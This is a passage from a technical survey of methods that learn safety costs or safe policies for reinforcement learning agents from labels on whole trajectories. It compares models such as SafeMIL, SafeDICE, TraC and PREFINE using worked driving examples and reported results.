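No reward based on position and action alone can express this rule. Suppose one run passes through the key zone but never reaches the treasure, another spends 40 steps in the treasure zone without the key, and a third does both. Their returns are 0, 0 and 40. If steps elsewhere earn zero reward, a memoryless reward must give the third run a return equal to the sum of the other two. The least-squares fit assigns 13.3 to the key visit and 13.3 in total to the 40 treasure steps. If the key visit lasted one step, an agent trained on this reward would do best to stay in the key zone, collect 13.3 at every step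 and ignore the treasure.

### Adding a hidden state

Early and colleagues add a hidden state $h$, which summarises whatever matters about the past:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

$G$ is the return and $\delta$ is the rule that updates the hidden state $h$ at each step. In the Key task, $h$ starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and remains 1 after that. The reward in the treasure zone is $h$.

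The learner sees the states, actions and returns, but not $r$, $\delta$ or $h$. It fits its own versions of all three by minimising the squared error over $N$ labelled trajectories:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G(\tau_i)-\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\hat r(s_{i,t},a_{i,t},\hat h_{i,t+1})\Big)^2.$$

This is easier to learn from numerical labels than from safety verdicts. In the Key task, a return of 37 means the agent spent exactly 37 steps in the treasure zone with the key.

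The formulation covers only hidden states that record past events without affecting later ones. For example, it covers whether a driver has looked over their shoulder, since looking doesn't change how the car moves, but not the temperature of the brakes, because hot brakes lengthen the next stop.

The hidden state can also describe the person who gives the labels. People who rate an experience afterwards tend to give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, so an agent trained on their ratings might learn to behave best at those moments. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should exploit such biases. It seems clearer that it shouldn't where safety is concerned, since a collision halfway through a drive does as much harm as one at the end.

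### Four models

The simplest of the four models has no memory. It scores each step separately and adds up the scores, which is the usual assumption in reward learning.

The other three use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads the steps in order and updates a memory vector. The *embedding-space LSTM*, which comes from earlier MIL research, condenses the whole run into its final memory and predicts the return from that. It doesn't produce step rewards, so Early and colleagues calculate them afterwards from the change in the predicted return:

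$$\hat r_t=\hat g_t-\hat g_{t-1}.$$

If the predicted return is 12 after 60 steps and 13 after 61, the 61st step gets a reward of 1.

The *instance-space LSTM* predicts a reward at every step and adds these up to get the return, so training adjusts the step rewards directly. The last model adds a skip connection, which passes the current step's features straight to the output network alongside the memory, so the memory only has to store history.

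Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two were enough for their tasks. A designer who doesn't know the safety rule would have to guess how large to make the memory.

### Accurate totals, inaccurate steps

They tested the models on five tasks in which the reward depends on something missing from the state:

| Task | Rule | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each treasure step loses 1 up to step 50 and earns 1 afterwards | Time |
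| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right, and each step inside earns 1 | Position and direction of the zone |
| Key | Each treasure step earns 1, but only with the key | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Each treasure step earns the charge level, which grows with time in a charging zone | Charge level |
| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover | Steps spent on the pad |

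The data for each of the first four tasks were 5,000 runs of random moves, selected for a variety of outcomes. The 9,762 Lunar Lander runs came from agents that had trained on the true reward. The table gives the mean squared error on unseen runs. For Lunar Lander, Early and colleagues divided all rewards by 100, and the step errors are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Model | Error in | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
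|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Return | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | Return | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | Return | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| With skip connection | Return | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| No memory | Step reward | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | Step reward | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
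| Instance-space LSTM | Step reward | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| With skip connection | Step reward | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The memoryless model predicted returns worst on every task. But models that predicted returns well did not always predict step rewards well. On Key, the embedding-space LSTM predicted returns best, yet its step rewards were hardly more accurate than the memoryless model's and had ten times the error of those from the model with the skip connection. On Timer, the embedding-space LSTM's predicted returns were typically off by about 2 and its step rewards by about 10, although the true step rewards only range from −1 to 1.

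The likely reason is that training never checked the network's intermediate predictions. Every training run in the first four tasks had 100 steps, so the network never had to predict the return of a shorter run. Even large errors in the intermediate predictions cancel when the step rewards are added up, so the total is still right.

Training the step rewards directly helped in some cases but not all. On Timer, the instance-space LSTM had a far lower return error than the memoryless model but a slightly higher step error. On Lunar Lander, the skip connection model's return error was less than a quarter of the memoryless model's, but its step error was about the same. Yes-or-no safety labels probably leave even more room for error than exact returns do.

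The Lunar Lander figures also overstate how well the models do, because they cover only the five out of ten with the lowest step error. Nobody could select those five without knowing the true step rewards. Most of the discarded models had got stuck predicting negative rewards for some steps and compensating with excessive rewards for others. This error can't occur in SafeMIL, OSIL, RLSF or TraCeS, because their costs can't be negative.

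Early and colleagues also swapped up to half of the return labels between trajectories on the four smaller tasks. The skip connection model was still the most accurate in most cases. Except for step rewards on Timer, it stayed more accurate than the memoryless model with correct labels until at least 30% of its labels were swapped. However, the errors were random rather than systematic, as in the label-noise tests of OSIL and TraCeS.

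### Training agents on the learned reward

They then trained agents on the rewards from the three LSTM models and added each model's memory to the state its agent saw. They scored the agents with the true reward. The skip connection model produced the best agents overall, and on Timer and Lunar Lander its agents outperformed even those that had the true reward and the true hidden state. Agents with the true reward but no hidden state did poorly because they couldn't see what the reward depended on.

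In Lunar Lander, only agents trained with the skip connection model reliably learned to hover, and their success is surprising given how inaccurate the step rewards were. The best such model gave higher rewards in the upper half of the hover zone, where the craft is less likely to drop out by accident, and some reward on the way up from the pad. The true reward had neither feature. These errors happened to make the task easier to learn, but an error in a safety cost could just as easily make a hazard look harmless.

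A test on the Key task shows how that might happen. Early and colleagues wrote a run by hand in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The model's memory gradually drifted into the region that normally meant the agent had the key, and the model began to predict reward. They suspect the training data contained very few runs like this, because they had made sure to include runs that reached the treasure with the key but had not done the same for runs that reached it without the key. If a learned safety cost drifted in the same way, it would start to treat a violation as safe once the violation had gone on long enough, and a policy trained to minimise the cost could learn to exploit this.

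### Giving the policy the same memory

Suppose a lane change is dangerous unless the driver has just looked over their shoulder, a rule that resembles the Key task. Looking alone is safe, changing lane alone is risky, and looking and then changing lane is safe. A memoryless cost could fit these three cases only if looking had a negative cost that cancelled the cost of the lane change. But then ten looks would offset ten unchecked lane changes, and looking after a lane change would count as much as looking before it. SafeMIL's cost is memoryless, so it cannot represent this rule.

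If a hidden state $h$ records the look, the cost becomes $\hat c(s,a,h)$. This is an ordinary cost if we treat the pair $(s,h)$ as the state, so PPO-Lagrangian or any other CMDP method can use it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the same principle for rewards, where enough memory turns a history-dependent reward into one that standard algorithms can handle.

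As in TraCeS, the policy and the critic must also receive $h$, or the constraint will depend on information missing from their inputs. Suppose the current policy looks before 90% of its lane changes, and a lane change without a look has a safety cost of 1. A critic that receives only positions and speeds predicts a cost of 0.1 for every lane change. Looking doesn't lower that prediction, so the critic gives the policy no incentive to look. A critic that also receives $h$ predicts 0 after a look and 1 without one. Supplying $h$ requires no extra sensors, because the cost network already computes it during the run.

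Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, tested the idea with yes-or-no safety labels. "Non-Markovian" means that the constraint depends on history. In one task, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a threshold. In another, a car could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A script labelled about 400,000 runs per task, along with shorter pieces of them, which is far more than people could label. A recurrent network learned to classify the runs and pieces with 97% to 99% accuracy.

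Low and Kumar then trained two versions of their agent on the same history-dependent safety scores, but gave the network's memory to the policy and critics in only one. The version with memory did better on Walker2D, Hopper and Car-Circle, though the other still performed decently on almost all tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state can be a clue to the past. This makes sense for the walking robot, because if it is moving fast now, it has probably been moving fast for a while. In the Key task, position is a much poorer clue to whether the agent has the key, which may be why removing the memory hurt more there. Both versions learned from a safety model with memory, so the experiment doesn't show how well a memoryless cost would have worked.

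### Scoring the whole history

Another approach is to make the history itself the instance, as Jia and colleagues do with their prefixes of mathematical reasoning. The first prefix that contains an error marks the faulty step. A classifier gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error, and the weighted mean that they use in place of maximum pooling is

$$\sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

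The temperature $\alpha$ controls how much weight goes to the highest scores. For scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.67 with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.90 with $\alpha=0.1$, while a very large $\alpha$ gives the plain mean of 0.37. Every prefix keeps some weight, so training corrects the intermediate predictions, unlike in the embedding-space LSTM. If $\alpha$ is too small, almost all the weight goes to one prefix and the predictions for the others get little training signal.

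Jia and colleagues report that the method finds errors better than earlier methods trained only on final answers. For a driving agent, scores like these would show when a run first became unsafe. The change in score from one prefix to the next, rather than the score itself, could serve as the cost of a step, as in the method of Gelo and colleagues.

A model with memory also can't learn a dependence unless its training segments are long enough to contain it. SafeMIL trains on segments of five or ten steps, so adding memory to its cost would not help if the driver looked 30 steps before changing lanes. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a history-dependent reward model trained on 200-step segments had trouble with longer runs of up to 1,000 steps. Cutting each run into 200-step pieces made the rewards rise and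 fall periodically. In a safety cost, each cut would also erase the record of whether the driver had looked.

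## Learning safe behaviour from trajectory labels without a cost model

Every method so far turns trajectory labels into a cost or reward for each step, then uses it to train a policy. If the goal is only a safe policy, learning a cost may be unnecessary. Errors in the learned cost carry over into the policy, and Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) argue in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that they accumulate over long trajectories. Several methods therefore train the policy directly from the labelled trajectories.

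### SafeDICE: subtracting the risky behaviour

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, a NeurIPS paper from 2023, start with the same kind of data as SafeMIL. They assume that every run in the mixed set comes from one of two policies, a safe one and a risky one, and that the labelled runs come from the same risky policy. Let $d_R$, $d_S$ and $d_M$ be the frequencies of a step in risky, safe and mixed runs, now as shares of all steps, and let $\rho$ be the risky share of the mixed set. Then $d_M=(1-\rho)\,d_S+\rho\,d_R$, and rearranging gives

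$$d_S=\frac{d_M-\rho\,d_R}{1-\rho}.$$

The formula recovers how often the safe policy takes each step, although nobody has identified a single safe run. The share $\rho$ is unknown, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that leaves no frequency negative, which is the smallest ratio $d_M/d_R$ over all steps. Here is the earlier example with four kinds of step, counted per 100 steps, when half of the mixed runs are risky:

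| Step | Risky | Mixed | Mixed ÷ risky | Estimated safe | Actual safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 78 | 84.5 | 1.08 | 92.4 | 91 |
| Braking hard | 8 | 5.5 | 0.69 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Following too closely | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Crossing on red | 10 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate of $\rho$ is 0.55, slightly above the true 0.5, so SafeDICE removes a little too much and eliminates crossing on red altogether. The estimate is good when some step is common in risky runs and rare in safe ones. If $\epsilon$ is the smallest ratio $d_S/d_R$ (0.1 here), the total variation distance between the estimated and actual safe frequencies is at most $\epsilon$. (Jang and colleagues give $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ because of a sign error in the proof, which hardly matters when $\epsilon$ is small.)

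In this example, SafeMIL's large-bag rule gave hard braking a cost of 1 and tailgating a cost of 0. SafeDICE copies the safe drivers' habits, including tailgating, without having to classify either behaviour as dangerous or safe.

In practice, SafeDICE trains a discriminator to tell risky steps from mixed ones and calculates the ratios from its output. The estimate of $\rho$ therefore depends on the discriminator's most extreme prediction. If the discriminator wrongly gives one step in the mixed set a 99% probability of being risky, the estimate drops to about 0.01, and SafeDICE removes almost nothing.

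The estimated frequencies may also be impossible for any policy to produce, since a car can leave a junction only as often as it arrives there. SafeDICE therefore finds the closest frequencies that satisfy this condition, and clones the mixed set with each step weighted by

$$w(s,a)=\exp\!\Big(\log\frac{d_M-\rho\,d_R}{(1-\rho)\,d_M}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)-1\Big).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier for each state, which works much like a prediction of future safety. A harmless turn gets less weight if it leads to a junction where most of the recorded behaviour is risky. SafeMIL's step weighting can't make this adjustment. On a simulated walking robot, removing the condition made the results worse.

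Jang and colleagues compared SafeDICE with PPL, which learns a reward for each step from the same labels, and with COptiDICE, which again had the true rewards and costs. The table gives the average true cost per run on three tasks:

| Task | Plain cloning | PPL | SafeDICE | COptiDICE | Safe runs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 184 | 230 | 155 | 98 | 72 |
| Walker | 152 | 128 | 69 | 78 | 56 |
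| Quadruped | 178 | 170 | 148 | 130 | 97 |

SafeDICE beat PPL on all three tasks, with only ten labelled runs on Walker. SafeDICE's costs on Cartpole and Quadruped were still far above those of the safe runs, even though the data came from exactly two policies, as the method assumes. In the SafeMIL paper's tests, SafeMIL had a lower mean cost than SafeDICE on five of the six tasks.

### Imitating good runs and avoiding bad ones

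Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, train the policy online, so it keeps producing new runs to learn from. They call a run good if its reward reaches a threshold and its cost is within the limit, and bad if its cost exceeds the limit or its reward falls below a second threshold.

The worked example has four routes from start to finish. Under the initial policy, the agent goes first to A or B with equal probability. From A it continues to B, C or D with equal probability, and B, C and D each lead straight to the end.

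| Route | Reward | Cost | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A, then D | 4 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| A, then B | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| B only | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

(These costs assume that D costs 2. The paper's table lists 1, which doesn't match the paper's expected costs.) If the limit is 3, only the route through C exceeds it. The method removes that route without having to work out whether A or C made it unsafe, then multiplies the probabilities of the other routes by 6/5. Expected reward rises from 3.5 to 3.6 and expected cost falls from 2 to 1.6.

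The new policy also goes to A less often, on 40% of runs instead of 50%, although the best policy is to always take A and then B, which would earn 5 at a cost of 2. A planner with the right costs would find that policy immediately, whereas filtering keeps the old proportions among the routes that remain.

Even when the costs are unknown, the method has a guarantee if an evaluator correctly identifies every run that breaks the limit. Removing those runs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives a new distribution, and any policy that produces it stays within the limit. However, such a policy may not exist. For example, suppose a driver turns left or right at each of two junctions, and only turning left twice breaks the limit. A policy that doesn't remember the first turn can rule out that run only by never turning left at one of the junctions, which also rules out a safe run.

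The practical algorithm, SIM, trains a network $K(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a step comes from a bad run rather than from a mixture of good runs and the policy's latest ones. PPO then maximises the sum of $\log\frac{1-K}{K}$ over steps. A step with $K=0.8$ contributes −1.39, and one with $K=0.2$ contributes 1.39. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would reward bad steps.) SIM therefore learns a score for each step from trajectory labels, but it never compares the total with a cost limit.

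On six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 18, SIM earned the highest reward of the safe methods. Those tests used the true costs to sort the runs. In a test on two tasks, SIM received only a script's labels of which runs broke the limit, and it still learned safe policies with competitive rewards. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the starting policy rarely produces a good run.

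### Turning the policy into a classifier

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, apply a similar idea to a fixed dataset in which every run has a known total cost and reward. Their method, TraC, doesn't use the costs of individual steps. It first separates the safe runs from the unsafe ones by comparing each run's total cost with the cost limit. The safe runs with the highest rewards form the desirable set, while all the unsafe runs and the safe runs with the lowest rewards form the undesirable set.

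It then trains a classifier to separate the two sets, but the classifier's score comes from the policy itself:

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is cloned from the whole dataset, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and a run with score $\psi$ has a modelled probability $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$ of being desirable. Suppose the reference policy runs a red light on 10% of approaches and the new policy on 1%. With $\alpha=1$ and no discount, running the light contributes $\log(0.01/0.10)=-2.3$ to a run's score. If the policies agree everywhere else, the run has a 9% probability of being desirable. Training can lower an undesirable run's score only by making the run's actions less likely under the new policy, so training the classifier also trains the policy.

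This doesn't avoid the problem of working out which actions to blame. Apart from the discount, a label affects every action in its run equally, and TraC relies on harmless actions appearing in both sets so that the increases and decreases in their probability cancel. If hard braking is more common in undesirable runs, the policy learns to brake less, just as a learned cost would penalise braking. In situations where every recorded driver braked, making braking less likely can only favour actions that nobody recorded. When Gong and colleagues trained TraC on undesirable runs alone, rewards were very low and costs were sometimes very high.

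With both sets, it did well on the 38 DSRL tasks. The table gives average reward and then average cost as a fraction of the limit:

| Tasks | Cloning safe runs | CDT | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

TraC was safe on every task in the last two groups. It always got more reward than cloning the safe runs did, and its average cost was below CDT's, even though CDT was given the true cost of every step. Without the reference policy, TraC's average reward on BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and its cost rose to 2.71 times the limit.

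### Repairing an existing policy

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a policy that already does its job well but unsafely, using 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Recorded runs rarely contain two actions in the same state, so PREFINE samples the second action from the current policy. It treats the recorded action as the better one if the run was safe and as the worse one if the run was unsafe.

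Every step therefore inherits the label of its run. If a driver brakes sensibly in an unsafe run, PREFINE favours the action the policy would have taken instead, even if that action is accelerating. To limit this problem, PREFINE also imitates the safe runs. The reward collapsed without this imitation term.

The published scores show PREFINE was safe on 11 of 12 DSRL tasks and SafeDICE on 10, with PREFINE earning more reward on 11. (The percentages in the paper's text give SafeDICE fewer safe tasks than the table does.) Verma and colleagues compared running times on only one task, where PREFINE took about 1.5 hours and SafeDICE over 10. One baseline looks suspiciously weak. A policy cloned from only safe runs had a safety cost of 3.2 times the limit on Walker2d and 4.2 times on Ant, but the same approach stayed well within the limit on both tasks in the DSRL tests, which used all the safe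 runs. The small sample of 100 runs may explain some of this difference.

### Does skipping the cost model help?

The most direct test comes from PreSa, which Gong and colleagues proposed along with their argument about accumulating errors. PreSa learns from yes-or-no safety labels on segments and from comparisons of which segment earns more reward. Its safety score has the same form as TraC's, but with the average score of all segments subtracted. PreSa was compared with Safe-RLHF, which first learned reward and cost models from human-style feedback and then used them to train CDT.

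On the 17 tasks with published scores, PreSa kept its cost below the limit on 14. Safe-RLHF did so on 4 and was exactly at the limit on one more. CDT was safe on only 7 of these tasks even with the true rewards and costs, so errors in the learned models can explain only a small part of the gap, and CDT explains much of the rest. PreSa also earned less reward than Safe-RLHF on average in all three groups of tasks, and about half as much on BulletSafetyGym (0.28 against 0.53).

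A smaller experiment used human labels on two driving tasks. Human evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 63% for Safe-RLHF, and also preferred PreSa's runs for how well they completed the task.

Haroon and Fleming weighted individual steps in the cloning using the exact true cost, so no step was wrongly blamed. On all five speed-limit tasks, this method or a variant that included later costs still exceeded the cost limit. The largest excess was on HalfCheetah, where the cost was 235 against a limit of 20. They explain that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, which step weights break up. But some settings worked on Point-Goal1, and on two tasks SafeMIL did about as well with step weights as with run weights.

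Selecting whole runs worked better. A classifier trained on 50 to 400 trajectory labels chose which runs to clone, and the resulting policies were safe on 11 to 13 of 15 tasks. Haroon and Fleming's main method, which scores runs using comparisons of short segments and uses 200 trajectory labels to decide how many to keep, was safe on 12. Training a policy directly on the same comparisons, without the 200 labels, succeeded on only 4. But when Haroon and Fleming replaced those labels with further comparisons, their method dropped to 4 as well, so the labels probably matter more than whether the policy learns directly from the comparisons.

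### What a separate cost allows

An engineer can check whether a learned cost is high near known hazards before training a policy with it. The cost can also be reused, as in RLSF, which used a cost learned on one robot to train another. RLSF's cost has a fixed scale, unlike SafeMIL's and OSIL's, so an engineer can also tighten the cost limit and retrain the policy without new labels.

With TraC, a tighter limit changes which runs are desirable. If people made the labels, someone would have to judge the runs again. TraC's policy provides a number for each step, such as the $-2.3$ for running the red light, but this measures only how far the policy has moved from the clone. The number depends on the robot's actions, so a robot with a different body can't use it.

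A selection of safe runs can also be reused. Haroon and Fleming use their 200 labels to test whether at most a quarter of the selected runs exceed the limit, with at most a 10% chance of wrongly approving a selection. Only 4 of the 15 tasks passed. When they retrained CDT on approved selections for these tasks, all 36 policies were safe, including those for two navigation tasks where CDT trained on the full data had exceeded the limit. Unlike a cost, a selection can't correct mistakes that the policy itself introduces. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy that cloned them had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20.

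## When trajectory labels reveal which steps are risky

A separate cost is worth checking and reusing only if it is high on the steps that cause the harm. Experiments so far suggest that trajectory labels can produce such a cost for speed limits, but less reliably for hazards on a map. Success depends on five conditions, each of which a designer can check at least roughly before relying on a learned cost.

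| Condition | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The labelling rule matches the pooling | Ask for labels on runs with one brief violation and on runs with many small ones |
| Risk depends only on what the model sees | Look for runs that are identical in the model's inputs but have different labels |
| Risky and harmless steps also occur apart | For each pair of manoeuvres, count the runs that contain one without the other |
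| The data cover what the policy will do | Compare how often the policy and the recorded drivers take each step |
| Label errors are few and not systematic | Have several people label the same runs, and see whether they disagree mostly about one manoeuvre |

### Steps that always occur together

Suppose that every recorded driver who ran the red light accelerated towards it first, and that nobody accelerated towards it and then stopped. The four drives from the start become:

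| Drive | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cruise, brake | safe |
| 2 | cruise, overtake | safe |
| 3 | cruise, brake, accelerate, run red light | risky |
| 4 | cruise, overtake, accelerate, run red light | risky |

The safe drives still clear cruising, braking and overtaking. But accelerating and running the light appear in exactly the same drives, so no label on a whole drive can separate them, and a million more drives of the same kind wouldn't help. At least three costs fit the labels perfectly. Each gives the risky drives a total of 1 and the safe drives a total of 0, but they disagree about two new drivers:

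| Cost | Accelerate | Run red light | New driver who accelerates, then stops | New driver who coasts through on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cost A ranks the driver who stops as safer, cost B ranks the other driver as safer, and cost C ranks them equally. A policy trained with cost B could learn to coast through red lights while staying within any cost limit. Testing the cost on held-out drives would not reveal the problem if accelerating and running the light also occur together in those drives.

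Under the standard MIL rule with correct labels, we can be certain about a step in only two cases. It is certainly harmless if it appears in a safe run, and certainly risky if it appears in a risky run whose other steps are all certainly harmless. We could call any other step harmless without contradicting a label, because every risky run that contains it has another step that could be the risky one. SafeMIL and OSIL have no runs labelled safe, so they can't classify any step with certainty this way and have to rely on how often steps occur in each collection.

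If the labels are exact total costs, each run gives an equation. Writing $n_{ij}$ for the number of times step $j$ occurs in run $i$, and $c_j$ for its cost, the equation is

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,c_j = C_i.$$

The equations determine the cost of every kind of step only if there are as many independent equations as kinds of step. Accelerating and running the light always occur the same number of times in each trajectory, so the equations determine the sum of their costs but not each cost separately.

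That sum is enough to determine the expected cost of some policies. A policy that drives like drive 1 half the time and like drive 3 the other half has an expected cost of 0.5 under A, B and C. In general, if a policy's expected counts are a weighted combination of the counts in the recorded runs, its expected cost is the same combination of those runs' total costs, however the cost is divided among steps. The ambiguity matters when a policy separates steps that the recorded drivers always combined.

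RLSF would give both accelerating and running the light a cost of 1, because neither ever appears in a safe segment. SafeMIL with very large bags would do the same if both were more common in risky runs than in safe ones. Penalising both steps is the cautious choice when the labels don't show which one is risky, but it also penalises a driver who accelerates and then stops. TraCeS could separate the two steps if a checkpoint fell between them, because the evaluator would label the drive acceptable up to that point. With checkpoints 20 steps apart, there often wouldn't be one between them.

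### What independence would give

MIL is much easier when the instances in a bag are independent draws from one distribution. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved this by reducing it to ordinary learning with one-sided label noise. Take one instance at random from each bag and give it the bag's label. As in RLSF, the only wrong labels are on negative instances that share a bag with a positive one. If a share $q$ of all instances are positive and each bag holds $r$ instances, a negative instance gets a wrong label with probability

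$$1-(1-q)^{r-1}.$$

With $q=0.04$ and $r=10$, a harmless instance of any kind gets the label "risky" 31% of the time, while a dangerous one always does. A learner with enough bags can tell these rates apart.

The reduction works for every class of rules learnable under one-sided noise. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that this includes every class known to be efficiently learnable from ordinary labels, although nobody had proved that it must include all efficiently learnable classes. For the ranges that Dietterich and colleagues used on the musk molecules, Blum and Kalai give an algorithm that needs a number of bags roughly proportional to $r$.

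However, the steps of a trajectory are not independent. A car that has just accelerated towards a light is more likely to run it than a car that is parking. Harmless steps therefore get false "risky" labels at different rates, and the rate is highest for steps that usually accompany danger. In the four drives above, accelerating is labelled "risky" every time, just like running the light, so the two rates that the proof relies on are equal.

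Even with independence, labels on whole runs reveal little when unsafe steps are common, as the calculation for RLSF showed. If only one step in a thousand is unsafe and each run has 1,000 steps, 37% of a harmless step's appearances would be in safe runs. The standard rule therefore works best when the recorded agents are already fairly safe.

Without independence, learning can also be computationally hard. *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* reports an earlier proof that learning the same kind of ranges from arbitrary bags is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. Neural networks, however, often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) gives efficient algorithms for bags with dependent instances, provided that the rule for labelling instances has a suitable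 form. But these algorithms are designed only to predict the labels of future bags, and costs A, B and C would all do this perfectly for drives like the recorded ones.

Wrong labels are less of a problem if they are random. If 10% of bag labels flip at random, the two rates in the example change from 100% and 31% to 90% and about 35%, which are still easy to tell apart. Exact elimination is more fragile. If somebody marks drive 3 safe by mistake, elimination treats running a red light as safe, and no step is left to explain why drive 4 was labelled unsafe. Such contradictions can help reveal labelling errors, but an evaluator who never objects to tailgating produces none, and several evaluators with the same blind spot would agree with one another.

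### Models that break the rule

A model may also fail to follow the labelling rule its designer intended. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial data to detect one such failure. The positive training bags contain positive instances. The negative training bags all contain a harmless, easily recognised marker that never appears in the positive training bags. In the test data, the marker appears in the positive bags instead. A model that follows the standard rule should ignore it.

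In a data set of drives, the driver might check the mirror in every safe drive and in none of the risky ones. A model trained on this data could learn to label a drive risky unless the driver checked the mirror. It would then label a drive safe if the driver checked the mirror and ran a red light.

Raff and Holt tested five prominent neural MIL models with 100,000 training bags. Four separated the training bags perfectly but ranked every positive test bag below every negative one. One of these four was the attention model from which SafeMIL borrows part of its set-up. Raff and Holt also count the fifth as a failure, but it did no better than chance even in training, so its result is little evidence of which rule it would learn. Two less widely used models, mi-Net and CausalMIL, passed. mi-Net scores each instance separately and uses the maximum as the bag score, so adding a harmless instance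 can never lower the bag score.

SafeMIL and OSIL add up nonnegative costs, so an extra mirror check can't lower a total either. But they compare segments of equal length, where a mirror check takes the place of another step. If mirror checks had a cost of 0 and every other step had a cost of 1, a ten-step segment would total 9 with one check and 10 without, which is the same mistake. In TraCeS, the memory could record the check and lower the cost of every later step.

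The test is also relevant to RLSF because an older method that passed it gives every instance its bag's label, as RLSF does. That method ranked the test bags almost perfectly but labelled only 77% of them correctly, so its errors must come mostly from where it set the threshold between positive and negative. RLSF's fixed threshold of one half has a similar weakness.

No model passed every test convincingly. In one test, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance, as if a drive were risky only when the driver hit something *and* failed to stop afterwards. The attention model solved this test perfectly, while mi-Net ranked the test bags completely backwards. Raff and Holt stress that passing a test does not prove that a model is correct. A designer who uses such tests still has to know which rule the people labelling the runs apply.

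### Good bag scores, poor instance scores

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, measured how well models label individual instances. They made bags from images of handwritten digits and scored the predictions with macro-F1. This metric penalizes both missed and false detections, averages over the classes, and equals 1 for a perfect model.

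| Model | Score on bags | Score on instances |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Attention MIL | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Loss-Attention | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Conjunctive MIL | 0.79 | 0.64 |

TransMIL had the best bag score and the worst instance score of the six models in this comparison. Conjunctive MIL scores each instance from its own features, then takes a weighted average. The other three in the table weight the features before predicting, so information from the whole bag affects each instance's prediction. SafeMIL, OSIL and RLSF score each step separately before pooling, as Conjunctive MIL does, which is the safer design by this evidence.

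Jang and Kwon go further and state a theorem that conjunctive pooling can learn instance labels even when instances depend on one another. This can't be true of hidden step labels in general. In the red-light example, two sets of step labels produce the same data, so no pooling function can be used to determine which set is right. Their definitions pair each training instance with the label of its bag, which may be why the theorem doesn't account for this problem.

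They also claim that models with recurrent features, which carry information from earlier steps, cannot learn instance labels. In a test on artificial web-traffic data, using these features in the predictions lowered instance-ranking quality from 0.68 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using them only to set the weights raised it to 0.71. But the claim is too broad, because Early and colleagues found that memory made the learned step rewards much more accurate when the reward depended on history. Memory helps if danger depends on the past, but otherwise it gives the network another way to assign the cost to the wrong step.

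### How much is lost without step labels?

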